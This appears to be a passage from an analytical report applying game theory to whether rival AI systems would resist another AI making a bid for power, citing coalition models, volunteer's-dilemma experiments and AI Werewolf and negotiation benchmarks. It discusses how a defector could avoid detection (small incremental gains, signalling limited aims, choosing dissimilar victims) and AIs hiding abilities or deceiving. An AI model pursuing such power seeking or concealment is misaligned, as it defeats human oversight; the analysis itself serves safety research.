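Park and Tegmark prove that once s is large enough, full unity gives the resisters their best chance, and each further split lowers that chance towards zero. They also prove this for a more general version of the model, where luck can matter more or less and either attackers or defenders can have an advantage. The table shows why the proof needs the condition on s. Division helps against a weak defector, because ten separate rivals can lose several battles before they lose the war, while the defector loses it after one defeat. Unity becomes better than two blocs only when the defector has more than half the combined strength of all ten rivals, which happens at about month 13.

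The early advantage of division is probably an artefact of the model, in which a defeated part adds nothing to the victor's strength and the resisters can win back lost ground. A defector whose power compounds would take over a beaten rival's machines and money and enter the next battle stronger. The collapse in the last column is harder to dismiss. At month 12 the rivals together have two and a half times the defector's power, but they still lose three times out of four if they fight separately.

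### Paying to unite

Uniting has a price. Each member pays a cost c at the start and receives a benefit b in every later period if its side wins. A member who discounts the future at rate r values that stream of benefits at b/(e^r − 1). Going from m₀ parts to a smaller number m₁ is then worthwhile for that member if

[q(m₁) − q(m₀)] × b/(e^r − 1) > c.

This is the same as the condition for individual action, except that the discounted benefit replaces L and the threat is taken as certain. Discounting can matter a great deal. A benefit of 10 per period is worth about 95 to a member with r = 0.1, but less than 10 to one with r = 0.7. In the example at month 12, uniting would raise the chance of victory by 46 percentage points. The first member would give up as much as 44 for that increase, and the second less than 5.

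Park and Tegmark also assume that the new coalition forms only if every member agrees. This removes the usual temptation to free ride, because a member that refuses to join leaves everyone divided and so can't benefit from a victory won by the others. In the example at month 12, with the probability of a bid at 40 per cent, a rival gains 18.6 by joining if its refusal would leave all ten to fight separately. It gains 8 if nobody else will fight. If the other nine will fight together with or without it, it gains only 0.9 by joining.

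Under a unanimity rule, the ten rivals would unite at about month 8.5 if the cost were 8, just before the 80 per cent window closes. If the cost were 20, which no rival would ever accept alone, they would unite at about month 12.4. But the rule describes separately owned AI systems poorly, because nobody can stop the willing ones from fighting without the most reluctant. It also lets a single hostile or bribed member stop the others from uniting.

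*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a simpler version of the same problem. It assumes that a victim does best by fighting alongside the other victim, worse by surrendering, and worst by fighting alone. The ten rivals are in this position at month 20, with a cost of 20. A rival loses an expected 114 if it fights alone, 100 if it gives in, and about 82 if it fights alongside all the others.

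### Five reasons to wait and see

Park and Tegmark derive five causes of disunity from their inequality. Myopic members have a high r, so they care too little about later benefits to make sacrifices now. Naive members underestimate the harm they would suffer in defeat relative to the sacrifice of helping. Collaborationists think they would gain from the other side's victory, which makes b negative, so they would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice. Defeatists overestimate s so much that they expect to lose whatever they do. Complacent members underestimate s and expect to win anyway.

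The last two are mistakes in the model because s is fixed and has a correct value. When the defector is growing, rivals with perfectly accurate information can hold each attitude in turn. In the example, moving from ten separate rivals to one coalition adds nothing to the chance of victory at month 4, about 47 percentage points at month 13, and only 21 at month 24. Rivals that see no point in uniting at month 4, or less and less point after month 13, are right about the current odds but leave out how those odds will change.

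Collaborationism may also be less of a mistake for an AI rival than Park and Tegmark think it is for a worker, since a rival that joins the defector might really get a share of the spoils. Myopia might be common too. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months could have little interest in later benefits, unless it cares about what happens after it is gone. Park and Tegmark did not study AI members of a coalition, so these are guesses about how their terms would apply.

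Park and Tegmark take their evidence from human conflicts. They write that many digital artists thought in 2022 that the threat from image generators was overblown, and that within a year the generators had improved enough to take away much of the artists' income. The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, went on strike for 146 days in 2023 and won significant protections against AI. During the strike one member, Justine Bateman, warned that in three years the unions would no longer have the same leverage. Park and Tegmark think this urgency probably helped the writers win. It may have, but they don't compare the writers with a similar union that waited. The writers were also already under threat themselves, so the case is weak evidence about whether future victims will accept losses to help present ones.

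The military examples show the harm of division more clearly than its causes. In North Africa in the Second World War, 36,000 British troops routed an Italian force of 150,000 and took 130,000 prisoners. The Italian positions were too far apart to support each other. Nobody was free riding or underestimating the enemy's ambitions, so the example supports the claim that divided forces are easier to defeat, but not the explanation of why potential allies stay divided. Park and Tegmark also quote AI executives whose words might encourage each of the five attitudes, but they acknowledge that the quotations don't prove an intent to divide anyone.

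They conclude that speed is essential, and that a promise to act only after clear signs of the threat may all but guarantee missing the best opportunities. In the example, by the time a rival is certain, the defector is ten times as strong as the rival. But they support early action with the case of a pandemic, where the danger is real and the only question is how soon to respond. A rival at month 0, by contrast, thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the system it faces is harmless. If rivals attacked on evidence that weak, nineteen of every twenty attacks would hit a system that was never making a bid for power.

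## What does the first rival to resist pay?

The examples so far use a single number, usually 8 or 20, for what a rival loses by resisting. That number combines several losses, which change in different ways as the defector grows.

The most obvious loss is from retaliation. A rival that attacks alone gives the defector a single target, and the defector can hit back if it survives. In the ten-rival example, the defector has a 33 per cent chance of surviving a lone attack at month 0, 67 per cent at month 8 and 89 per cent at month 16. The damage it can do also grows each month, so the expected loss from retaliation rises for both reasons.

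The first rival to resist also uses computing power and money on the fight, while the others can put theirs into growth. If every rival's power doubles every eight months, one that uses a fifth of its resources to fight falls 2.6 months behind the others and stays behind, and one of them may make the next bid for power. This loss will usually grow with delay too, because a larger defector takes more effort to remove.

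A resister also reveals what it can do. To show that another system is planning a takeover, it may have to disclose how it found out and which weaknesses in other systems it can exploit. An AI with goals that its developer wouldn't approve of has a particular reason to avoid drawing attention. How much a resister reveals depends mostly on how it resists, so it doesn't necessarily reveal more as the defector grows more powerful. But a harder fight may force it to use abilities it would rather keep secret.

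The risk of being blamed for resisting falls over time. If a rival attacks a harmless system, the rival's developer may have to pay damages or may shut the rival down. In the example, the rivals' estimate of the chance that the system is harmless falls from 95 per cent at month 0 to 20 per cent by month 16.

Suppose a rival loses 10 in blame if it attacks a harmless system, and a defector that survives an attack does damage equal to its relative power, d. If we leave out the other two losses, the expected loss from going first is 9.5 at month 0, falls to about 7 at month 14, and climbs to 15 by month 20. On these invented figures, the expected loss is lowest almost five months after the coalition's 80 per cent window closes. A constant loss of 8 is a fair approximation until about month 16 and much too low after that.

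### Why more rivals can mean less resistance

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game that isolates the first resister's problem. Each of N players decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. Everyone receives a benefit v if at least one player volunteers, and nothing otherwise. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than v. The game fits a case where a report from any one rival would get the defector shut down.

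If the players could settle who volunteers, one would pay and all would benefit. Equal rivals that can't communicate have no way to pick one, so the natural prediction is that they all volunteer with the same probability p. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice, if volunteering and staying out are equally good. Volunteering yields v − c for certain. Staying out yields v unless all the others stay out too, so

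v − c = v × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)].

The probability that the other N − 1 players all stay out must therefore be c/v. It follows that the probability that nobody volunteers is

(c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the result when volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Rivals | Each volunteers with probability | Nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
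| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding rivals makes it more likely that nobody volunteers, because each relies on the others. Each volunteers just often enough that any one rival faces a 20 per cent risk of all the others staying out. With two rivals, each stays out 20 per cent of the time, so both stay out only 4 per cent of the time. With a hundred, any given rival is almost certain to stay out, so the risk that nobody volunteers is nearly 20 per cent. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this risk still grows with the number of rivals when only one of the volunteers has to pay, so the fear of paying needlessly alongside others doesn't explain the increase.

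People do better than this. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros per person, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. The predictions in the table come from the formula above.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Predicted | Volunteered at €8 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
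| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 1% |
| About 100 | 21% | 1% | 18% | under 1% |

In groups of three, 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher. Every larger group had at least one, although under the formula the chance of a volunteer in a group of 15 is only 52 per cent at the lower cost and 21 per cent at the higher. Only one group of 39 and one of about 100 were tested at each cost, so their results could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the six groups of 15 at each cost.

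Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of two to twelve over twenty rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts the theory. Adding some randomness to people's choices can explain this, since a large group has more people who might volunteer by chance and needs only one. It is unclear whether larger groups of AI rivals would also be more likely to produce a volunteer. Systems that calculate precisely may follow the theory more closely than students do, and a hundred copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

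The experiments also guaranteed that one volunteer would succeed. Against a defector that has already grown, a stray volunteer will probably lose.

### How long do rivals wait?

Real rivals can watch one another and act later if nobody else has, which turns the dilemma into a waiting contest. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses such a contest among people who would all gain equally if somebody acted, but who would lose different amounts by acting themselves. Each knows only their own loss. Those who would lose more wait longer, so the person who would lose least goes first.

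With equal costs that everyone knows, the length of the wait takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose each rival loses w for every month that nobody acts, perhaps because the defector is taking its customers, and acting costs c. Let λ be the rate at which each rival acts, so that over a short time dt it acts with probability λ dt. A rival that waits for that time instead of acting now

- loses w dt from the delay;
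- saves c if one of the other N − 1 rivals acts first, which happens with probability (N − 1)λ dt.

In equilibrium the loss and the expected saving must be equal. If waiting were better, everyone would wait, and if acting were better, everyone would act at once, which would give each of them a reason to hold back. So w = (N − 1)λc, and

λ = w / ((N − 1)c).

The N rivals together act at N times this rate, and the expected delay is one divided by that total, or

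(N − 1)c / (Nw).

With c = 8 and w = 1, two rivals take an average of 4 months before one resists, and ten take 7.2. The average delay never exceeds c/w, or 8 months here, for any number of rivals. Lecture notes by Jeremy Bulow, which another author revised in 2003 and 2004, use the same reasoning for a contest between two players.

Now let the cost of acting grow at rate g. A rival that waits for dt also faces a cost that is higher by gc dt, so the balance becomes (N − 1)λc = w + gc, and

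λ = w / ((N − 1)c) + g / (N − 1).

A rising cost therefore makes rivals act sooner, because the cost of acting will be higher if they wait. If c starts at 8 and doubles every four months, each of the ten rivals acts at a rate of 3.3 per cent a month at month 0, compared with 1.4 per cent if c is constant. The chance that at least one rival has acted reaches one half after 2.3 months, compared with 5 months if c is constant.

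This holds only while acting is still worthwhile. If each rival stands to lose 100, the cost of acting overtakes that loss at month 14.6, and after that nobody acts. The probability that nobody has acted by then is about 3 per cent, or 6 per cent if delay does no harm except to raise the cost (w = 0). The volunteer's dilemma gives exactly the same 6 per cent for ten players with c = 8 and v = 100. In that case, being able to watch each other and wait does not make the rivals any more likely to avoid disaster.

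The biologists' version of this contest begins with emperor penguins at the edge of the ice. Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, quote Richard Dawkins's account of how the birds hesitate to dive because a seal may be waiting, though once one has dived the rest will know. In their model, each player risks death at a rate s until somebody volunteers, and the volunteer dies with probability D. Each player volunteers at the rate

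[D′ + s(1 − D)] / ((N − 1)D),

where D′ is the speed at which the volunteer's risk rises. This has the same form as the formula above, with D in place of c, D′ in place of gc, and s(1 − D) in place of w. Shapira and Eshel assume that D never reaches one and that everybody eventually dies if nobody volunteers, so a late volunteer always has something to gain. Rivals facing a defector may not.

Shapira and Eshel also find that if the volunteer's risk is falling quickly enough, and waiting is fairly safe, nobody should volunteer yet, whatever the others do. Rivals whose evidence is improving are in a similar position, since each month makes them less likely to attack a harmless system. This makes resistance much less likely in the ten-rival example, where the cost stays at 8 and suspicion starts at 5 per cent. Rivals have almost no reason to move before they become certain at month 17.3, when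 a lone attack is worth 9.1 to the rival that makes it. By month 18.1 it is worth less than 8. The contest therefore lasts less than a month, with little to gain from winning it, and there is an 86 per cent chance that nobody acts at all. One rival did act in the earlier version of this example, but that version assumed the ten had already settled which one it would be.

Experiments with a time limit differ on how long people wait to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes one by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all three. About 84 per cent of the groups managed it, roughly two thirds of them at the very last moments. In another, by Otsubo and Rapoport, members of groups of nine volunteered earlier than the theory predicts. About one in six of the groups of three failed even though they knew exactly when their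 time would run out, whereas an AI's rivals would have to guess when it will be too late to resist.

### When one rival is stronger

Unequal rivals can avoid waiting for each other to act if everyone knows who has most to gain from acting. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) studies jobs that somebody has to do and nobody wants. It assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits, and that each person has a date after which the job is no longer worth doing. The person with the latest date will eventually be the only possible volunteer. The others know this and wait, so that person gains nothing by delaying and does the job immediately. Other things equal, the volunteer is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

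A closing window gives rivals such dates. In the ten-rival example with a cost of 8, an ordinary rival would no longer fight alone after month 18, but one with four times the power would still be willing until month 26. Everyone can see that the strong rival would eventually have to fight alone, so it has no reason to wait for the others and can attack at month 4, as soon as doing so alone is worthwhile. But this relies on the rivals knowing one another's strength, and AI systems and companies often keep their abilities secret. If costs are private, as Bliss and Nalebuff assume, the rival with the lowest cost still goes first, but only after a delay.

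The volunteer's dilemma also has a stranger equilibrium in which the strongest player is the least likely to act. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) gives the example of three people who see somebody drowning when only one of them can swim. When all three randomise whether to jump in, the two who can't swim are more likely to do so. They risk more by jumping, so they are indifferent between jumping and waiting only if the swimmer is sufficiently unlikely to act.

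Diekmann tested this on 328 students in Mannheim, each of whom made one choice in a game with a benefit of 100 points. He analysed the 301 who had understood the payoffs. In pairs, the students behaved much as common sense suggests:

| Cost to strong player | Cost to weak player | Strong players who refused | Weak players who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 33% | 55% |
| 20 | 80 | 16% | 93% |
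| 10 | 50 | 5% | 81% |

When both players had a cost of 50, 39 per cent refused. So when the difference in strength was large and visible, most people could tell who should act without any discussion.

The results for groups of five were less encouraging, because a small advantage made almost no difference. A strong player with a cost of 40, grouped with four others with a cost of 50, refused 70 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for players in groups where everyone had a cost of 50. Diekmann didn't test a larger advantage in groups of five, and each result rests on fewer than about thirty students. Still, a rival that is only slightly ahead of nine others probably can't be relied on to act for all of them.

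Even a much stronger rival may hesitate to fight if doing so would use up its lead and leave it the weaker party in the next dispute.

### When going first pays

A developer or government could reward the first rival to resist by offering money, computing power or a guarantee against shutdown to any AI that exposes a power bid. An AI that reports a competitor may also gain the trust of the people who run it, while the competitor loses its machines. Humans have an advantage in making such offers because courts and contracts can hold them to their word, whereas a defector has already shown that it breaks agreements.

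In the waiting contest, a reward for the first resister reduces the net cost of acting. With a cost of 8, a certain reward of 4 would cut the expected delay for ten rivals from 7.2 months to 3.6. If the reward were above 8, the rivals would race to act first. Bilodeau and Slivinski similarly note that a large enough office and a light enough teaching load would end a university department's search for a volunteer to chair it.

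A reward that depends on winning has to be much larger. At month 8 of the example, a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bid is real, and would have a one in three chance of defeating it alone. A lone attack would then be worthwhile only if the prize were at least 20. The prize would have to be 60 at month 4 and 140 at month 0, and the last figure is more than the rival would lose if the bid succeeded. Rewarding every accusation would avoid the need for such large prizes but encourage false accusations. Rewards should therefore work best for reporting, because the rival loses less by reporting than by fighting, and humans can check the claim before they reward it.

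The defector's own machines and money are another possible reward, though they give rivals a reason to wait. A lone victor that takes everything adds d to its own power, and it wins with probability 1/(1 + d), so its expected haul is

d / (1 + d).

A rival's expected gain from attacking the defector is a third of the rival's own power at month 0 and nearly nine tenths at month 16. The gain rises because the defector has more power to take, even though the attack is less likely to succeed. The victor can also become a danger, since a rival that absorbed the defector at month 8 would be three times as strong as any other.

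Competition over the spoils could still lead rivals to resist sooner. Bilodeau and Slivinski's result assumes that everyone would rather somebody else did the job, and they note that otherwise a person might volunteer just to keep another from getting it. A company might move against a defector early to keep a competitor from getting the defector's data centres. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg study groups that compete to act first, and find that the free-rider problem persists within each group because every member would still rather a colleague did the work.

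The best reason to go first may be that others will follow. In the example, a second rival won't join a fight at month 8 while it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the bid is real. If the first clash proves the bid real, a second rival and then a third would find joining worth a loss of 8, though a fourth would not. The first resister's chance of winning would rise from 33 to 60 per cent, and its expected gain from 6.7 to 12. If rivals could count on this, going first would become worthwhile at about month 4.5 instead of month 12, well inside the coalition's 80 per cent window. Each would still prefer another to take the initial risk, but a much smaller reward would be enough to persuade one to go first.

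All this depends on the other nine being able to tell from the clash which of the two is making the bid. From outside, a rival attacking a defector may look just like a defector attacking a rival. If the others can't tell the difference, they may stay out or join the wrong side.

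## Can rivals tell a power bid from ordinary growth in time?

A clash between two systems at least shows everyone else that something is wrong, but a power bid may go on for months without one. During that time, the defector gathers the same computing power, money and allies as a system that only wants to sell good translations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* stresses that the degree of ambition matters: most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. A rival that sees another system getting richer learns only that the system is one of many that gather resources, nearly all of them harmless.

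Human power grabs are also hard to recognize early. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a few people could use AI to seize a state, notes that company heads and heads of state have everyday reasons to want AI systems loyal to them, whether or not they ever plan a coup. In one of its scenarios, some engineers want to give a new system ethical constraints that go beyond the law, and the managers refuse because this would harm productivity. The refusal would look like an ordinary business decision to an observer, but it would leave the system willing to obey a later instruction to build secret loyalties into its successor.

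### How much does growth prove?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence if defector) / Pr(evidence if harmless).

In the ten-rival example, the rivals start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that they face a bid, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose they learn that the system has signed a large contract for computing power. If 90 per cent of defectors would do this, and 60 per cent of harmless systems that are doing well would too, the news multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to 7 per cent.

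Whether such weak signs add up in time depends on how sure a rival has to be before fighting. The table uses the earlier cost of 8 and loss of 100, and each of the ten bears the cost of 8 if they fight together. It assumes one sign of this strength arrives every two months.

| Month | Signs seen so far | Belief a lone rival needs | Signs needed | Belief ten united rivals need | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
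| 0 | 0 | 12% | 3 | 8% | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 16% | 4 | 9% | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 24% | 5 | 10% | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 40% | 7 | 11% | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 72% | 10 | 14% | 3 |

The united rivals have enough evidence to justify resisting by month 4, when they would still win 91 per cent of the time. A lone rival never has enough, because by month 12 six signs have raised its belief that the AI is a defector to only 37 per cent, when it needs 40 per cent, and the requirement keeps rising faster than the belief. The original example was more favourable to the lone rival because it simply assumed that suspicion doubled every four months. Going from 40 to 80 per cent between months 12 and 16 takes evidence six times as likely from a defector as from a harmless system, and growth alone is unlikely to provide that.

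Even the table is probably too optimistic, because it treats the signs as independent. One popular product can bring in money, a computing contract and a meeting with a minister, and a rival that counts these as three separate signs will become too suspicious.

More conspicuous evidence would let a rival tell sooner. Suppose 30 per cent of defectors would copy themselves early on to machines that nobody had given them, and only 1 per cent of harmless systems would. A rival that discovers such copies should raise its belief from 5 to 61 per cent. But the other 70 per cent of defectors would not copy themselves, perhaps because they know that others are watching for it, so a rival that looks for copies and finds none should lower its belief only to 3.6 per cent.

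The general theory of power seeking doesn't help much either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may predict little. We often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This is a problem for rivals, because they can learn the most about a system's intentions from its position when it is already close to winning.

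### When the first attack could mean two things

Suppose the defector does attack somebody. This is much better evidence than a contract, but it may still leave the others unsure whether they are next. Che and colleagues build their model around this doubt. An attacker faces two possible victims, and only the attacker knows what control of each would be worth to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone knows that it values the first victim at least as highly as the other, whom we can call the bystander. Each attack costs the attacker a. The game then runs as follows:

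1. The attacker decides whether to attack the first victim.
2. The first victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the bystander sees this and decides whether to join.
3. Unless the two have fought together, the attacker decides whether to attack the bystander as well.

A conquered victim loses L, and a victim that fights pays c. The attacker wins with probability p₁ against one victim and p₂ against both. As mentioned earlier, victims do best by fighting together and worst by fighting alone:

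p₂L + c < L < p₁L + c.

Only doubt about the attacker's aims can keep the bystander out of the fight. If the bystander knew that it was next, it would join, and the first victim would fight because it could count on help. The bystander chooses after seeing the first victim fight, so it doesn't risk being left to fight alone. It also can't free ride, because the attacker can still come for it even if the first victim wins alone. If a lone victory did end the threat, the attacker could divide its rivals even more easily.

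Now suppose the bystander has that doubt, and everyone expects the first victim to surrender. The attacker strikes whenever the first victim is worth more than a. The bystander's danger is then

φ(a) = Pr(second target worth attacking | first attacked).

Staying out costs the bystander φ(a)L on average, while joining costs p₂L + c. It therefore stays out if

φ(a) ≤ κ = p₂ + c/L.

The quantity κ is the belief threshold, the probability of being next at which the bystander is indifferent between joining and staying out.

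For a concrete case, draw two values independently, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and assign the higher one to the first victim. Both exceed a with probability (1 − a)², and at least one does with probability 1 − a². Dividing gives

φ(a) = (1 − a) / (1 + a).

With p₂ = 0.2 and c/L = 0.3, κ is 0.5. At an attack cost of 0.1, the bystander has an 82 per cent chance of being next, so it joins the resistance. At an attack cost of 1/3, the chance falls to exactly 50 per cent, and at that cost or higher the attacker can succeed in dividing its opponents. The bystander stays out, the first victim gives in rather than fight alone, and the attacker can then turn on the bystander. In this model, uncertainty is enough to defeat the resistance even though nobody shirks.

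Costlier attacks make it easier to divide the victims. When an attack costs little, even a mildly ambitious system would make one, and it would probably find the bystander worth attacking too. When an attack brings heavy penalties and lost customers, the bystander infers that the attacker had an unusual reason to target this particular victim. In the example, nobody attacks at costs between 0.2 and 1/3, because the victims would unite and the attacker would lose more than it could gain. At 1/3 their unity can break, and 89 per cent of possible attackers then strike the first victim. Half of these go on to attack the bystander.

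That jump assumes that the victims give in whenever giving in is consistent with what everyone expects. United resistance is also possible at costs above 1/3. If everyone expects the victims to unite, only an attacker with large ambitions would strike, so an attack is alarming and the bystander is right to join. If everyone expects surrender, attackers with narrow aims strike too, so a bystander with the same evidence can reasonably hope that the trouble ends with its neighbour. In an in-between outcome, an attacker hoping for surrender sometimes meets a united defence.

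As the defector grows, the belief threshold κ rises. If the defector's chance of beating both victims rises from 0.2 to 0.4, κ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and division can succeed at any attack cost above 0.18. At a chance of 0.7, κ reaches 1, and the bystander gains nothing by joining even when it is certain to be next. A rival that waits for better evidence may therefore need stronger evidence than it did when it started waiting.

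### Why this victim?

Whether a bystander joins can depend on what the attacker stood to gain from the first victim. At an attack cost of 0.3, the bystander's chance of being next is 54 per cent, and it barely joins. Suppose it then becomes public that the first victim holds something worth an extra 0.2 to the attacker, such as a chip design that nobody else has. Even an attacker with no interest in the bystander would have had more reason to strike, so the attack is weaker evidence of a threat to the bystander. Its chance of being next falls to just under 50 per cent, and it stays out.

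The attacker can encourage this reading by presenting its grievance as limited, as Hitler did over the Sudetenland in 1938. Che and colleagues treat such talk as a signal about the gap between the two victims' value to the attacker. In the same example, a believable signal that the gap is more than 0.2 cuts the bystander's danger from 54 to 40 per cent. A signal that the gap is smaller raises it to 86 per cent, so the first victim has a strong reason to argue that the attack is part of a larger plan. Che and colleagues assume these signals are true. A defector's claims would convey less if it lied freely, but they could still give a nervous bystander an excuse to do nothing.

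The similarity between the victims matters even more. At an attack cost of 0.5, with independent values, both victims are worth attacking in 25 per cent of cases, and the bystander's danger is 33 per cent. If the values are linked so that both are worth attacking in 40 per cent of cases, the danger doubles to 67 per cent. Two AI systems that run on the same supplier's chips and compete in the same markets would therefore have good reason to treat an attack on either as a warning to the other. A clever defector might start with a rival unlike any of the others.

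Che and colleagues also consider bystanders who don't weigh the evidence objectively. Some take comfort in believing they are safe. If a bystander values this comfort as much as it cares about its real losses, and can convince itself that the danger is half what it really is, its belief threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Others imagine that staying neutral will earn the attacker's goodwill, although neutrality doesn't make them a less valuable target. These are human biases, but they could also affect how AI rivals respond, because humans own those AIs and may decide whether they are allowed to resist.

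When there is a third potential victim, even a sensible bystander may wait because it expects help later. Suppose a fallback ally would defend it with 80 per cent probability. With κ at 0.5, the bystander's average loss from a later attack would then be 0.6L instead of L. At a 54 per cent risk of attack, the expected loss is about 0.32L from waiting and 0.5L from joining now. The ally might also deter the later attack, which makes waiting more attractive. So a well-protected rival can be the least willing to help an exposed one.

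Che and colleagues' model fits a compounding defector imperfectly. As in Park and Tegmark's model, the attacker doesn't grow stronger by conquering, so the model leaves out one reason for the bystander to join early. It also begins with an attack that everybody can see, while a patient defector may avoid attacking openly. Che and colleagues use their historical cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it.

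### Slices too thin to notice

Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader who eliminated his opponents in Hungary one group at a time, called his method "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) analyses the same method in international politics as a series of small faits accomplis, in which a state takes something limited and leaves other states to accept it or risk a war. It identifies five conditions that make the method attractive: retaliation would hurt the states that attempt it, the gains are unlikely to be reversed, each step is easy, further gains are available, and the expanding state can calm fears about what it will take next.

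A defector that expands through business could meet all of these conditions. It might buy a small supplier, then sign an exclusive deal for data, then take over hosting a competitor's backups. Rivals would hurt themselves by cutting off a large customer over any one of these steps, and few courts would undo a legal purchase. Each step would also have a commercial explanation that might well be true.

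Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, offers a reason why small losses may provoke no resistance at all. The work asks why capitalism has outlasted so many predictions of its end, and part of it models when people revolt. People in the model judge their living standard against what they are used to, and each year this reference point moves a fraction γ of the way towards their actual standard. A large recent loss makes people more willing to gamble, because a further loss feels less painful on top of it. Revolt is worthwhile only while the gap between the reference point and reality is larger than some threshold ε. A sudden loss of size Δ opens a window that closes after

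k* = ln(Δ/ε) / ln(1/(1 − γ))

years. With a threshold of 10 and γ = 0.3, a sudden loss of 20 leaves people ready to revolt for about two years, after which they have got used to being poorer. This is a different way for a window to close, because it doesn't require the regime to get any stronger.

Ova concludes that losses which stay below the threshold in each period never open a window, "however large their sum". The model's equations imply a stricter limit, because people adapt only partly each year and the unabsorbed losses accumulate. With a steady yearly loss δ, the gap grows towards δ/γ, so a defector avoids ever opening a window only if δ is at most γε. In the example, losing 5 a year opens a window in the third year, although 5 is only half the threshold. Losing 2.5 a year never opens one, even after ten years and a total loss of 25. A defector would therefore have to keep yearly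 losses smaller than Ova's summary suggests, and one whose power compounds at full speed will eventually cause losses large enough to notice.

It isn't clear that AI rivals would adapt in this way. Ova takes the speed of adaptation from surveys of human happiness and acknowledges that applying it to revolt is an assumption. The historical cases are four famous revolutions that succeeded, and Ova doesn't count the windows that closed without a revolt. An AI with complete records could compare its position today with its position two years ago and notice the whole loss. But an alarm that compares each month with the average of the last few months would miss a slow decline, just as people in the model do.

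Recognition also has to be shared. Ova uses a standard result about revolts in which each person who joins gives up t and gains 1 if the regime falls, which happens if a large enough share of the population takes part. When people have only private evidence, even if it is almost perfect, the revolt succeeds only if the share needed is below 1 − t. With t = 0.7, that threshold is 0.3, so a regime that would fall to half the population survives. A sufficiently clear public signal makes a larger revolt possible again, because everybody knows that everybody else has seen it. No number of private messages back and forth has the same effect. Ten rivals may therefore each work out privately what the defector is doing and still fail to act.

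### Would AI rivals be better detectives?

AI rivals do have some advantages over human observers. They can read millions of log entries in the time a person needs to read a page, and those that host or trade with the defector may have useful logs. A rival trained much like the defector may have a good idea of how such a system would misbehave. As mentioned earlier, failed bids by weaker systems would also help.

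The best available tests are games in which AI agents have to find a hidden enemy. In Werewolf, a few players secretly eliminate others each night, and each day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in this game and five similar ones. As villagers, the two best models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, cast 77 and 76 per cent of their votes against werewolves, compared with 43 per cent for random voting. They did better on the second day than on the first, as evidence built up. But nine of the ten models were no better than chance in at least one of the six games, and the smallest model voted for a werewolf only 16 per cent of the time. Stronger models might do better, but they would also face opponents that are better at lying.

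He and colleagues also found that clumsy schemes fail badly. They gave GPT-5-mini werewolves a strategy guide that the model had written from the rules alone. Following its advice, both werewolves openly called test votes on the first day in 95 per cent of games to see who objected. The villagers put 82 per cent of their votes on them, and the werewolves' win rate fell from 37 to 18 per cent. A guide that the model wrote after ten practice games raised it to 67 per cent. The same kind of practice raised the villagers' win rate much less, from 63 to 72 per cent. Practice made little difference in the two other games tested, so its effect may be peculiar to Werewolf. Still, rivals can't assume that a defector which has seen other bids fail will repeat their mistakes.

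*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 100 games of Werewolf. The werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner. When agents called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 per cent of the time, but the speakers themselves labelled 69 per cent of all statements as deceptive, so the agents did little better than if they had called every statement deceptive. Observers flagged werewolves about 60 per cent of the time and ordinary villagers about 50. If an AI's suspicion of a real system were no more accurate than that, it would raise a 5 per cent belief that the system was making a bid for power to only 6 per cent. The paper's summary gives 7,320 analysed statements but its breakdown by role gives 324, so the exact figures call for some caution. Suspicion of the werewolves rose from 52 to over 60 per cent over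 the rounds, which again suggests that time helps the observers.

Rivals watching a growing AI company can't be sure they face an enemy, as players in Werewolf can, and they may be helping it. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had AI agents play a conquest game similar to Risk, in which each player has a secret objective and sees only the territory next to its own. The agents reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations, although, judging by their private reasoning, they sent deceptive messages in about 20 per cent of them. They promised to send troops to support an opponent about six times as often per deal as human players did. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to ask for more such support, the agents' win rate rose from 22 to 31 per cent. Players helped opponents even though they knew that only one player could win and couldn't see each other's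 objectives.

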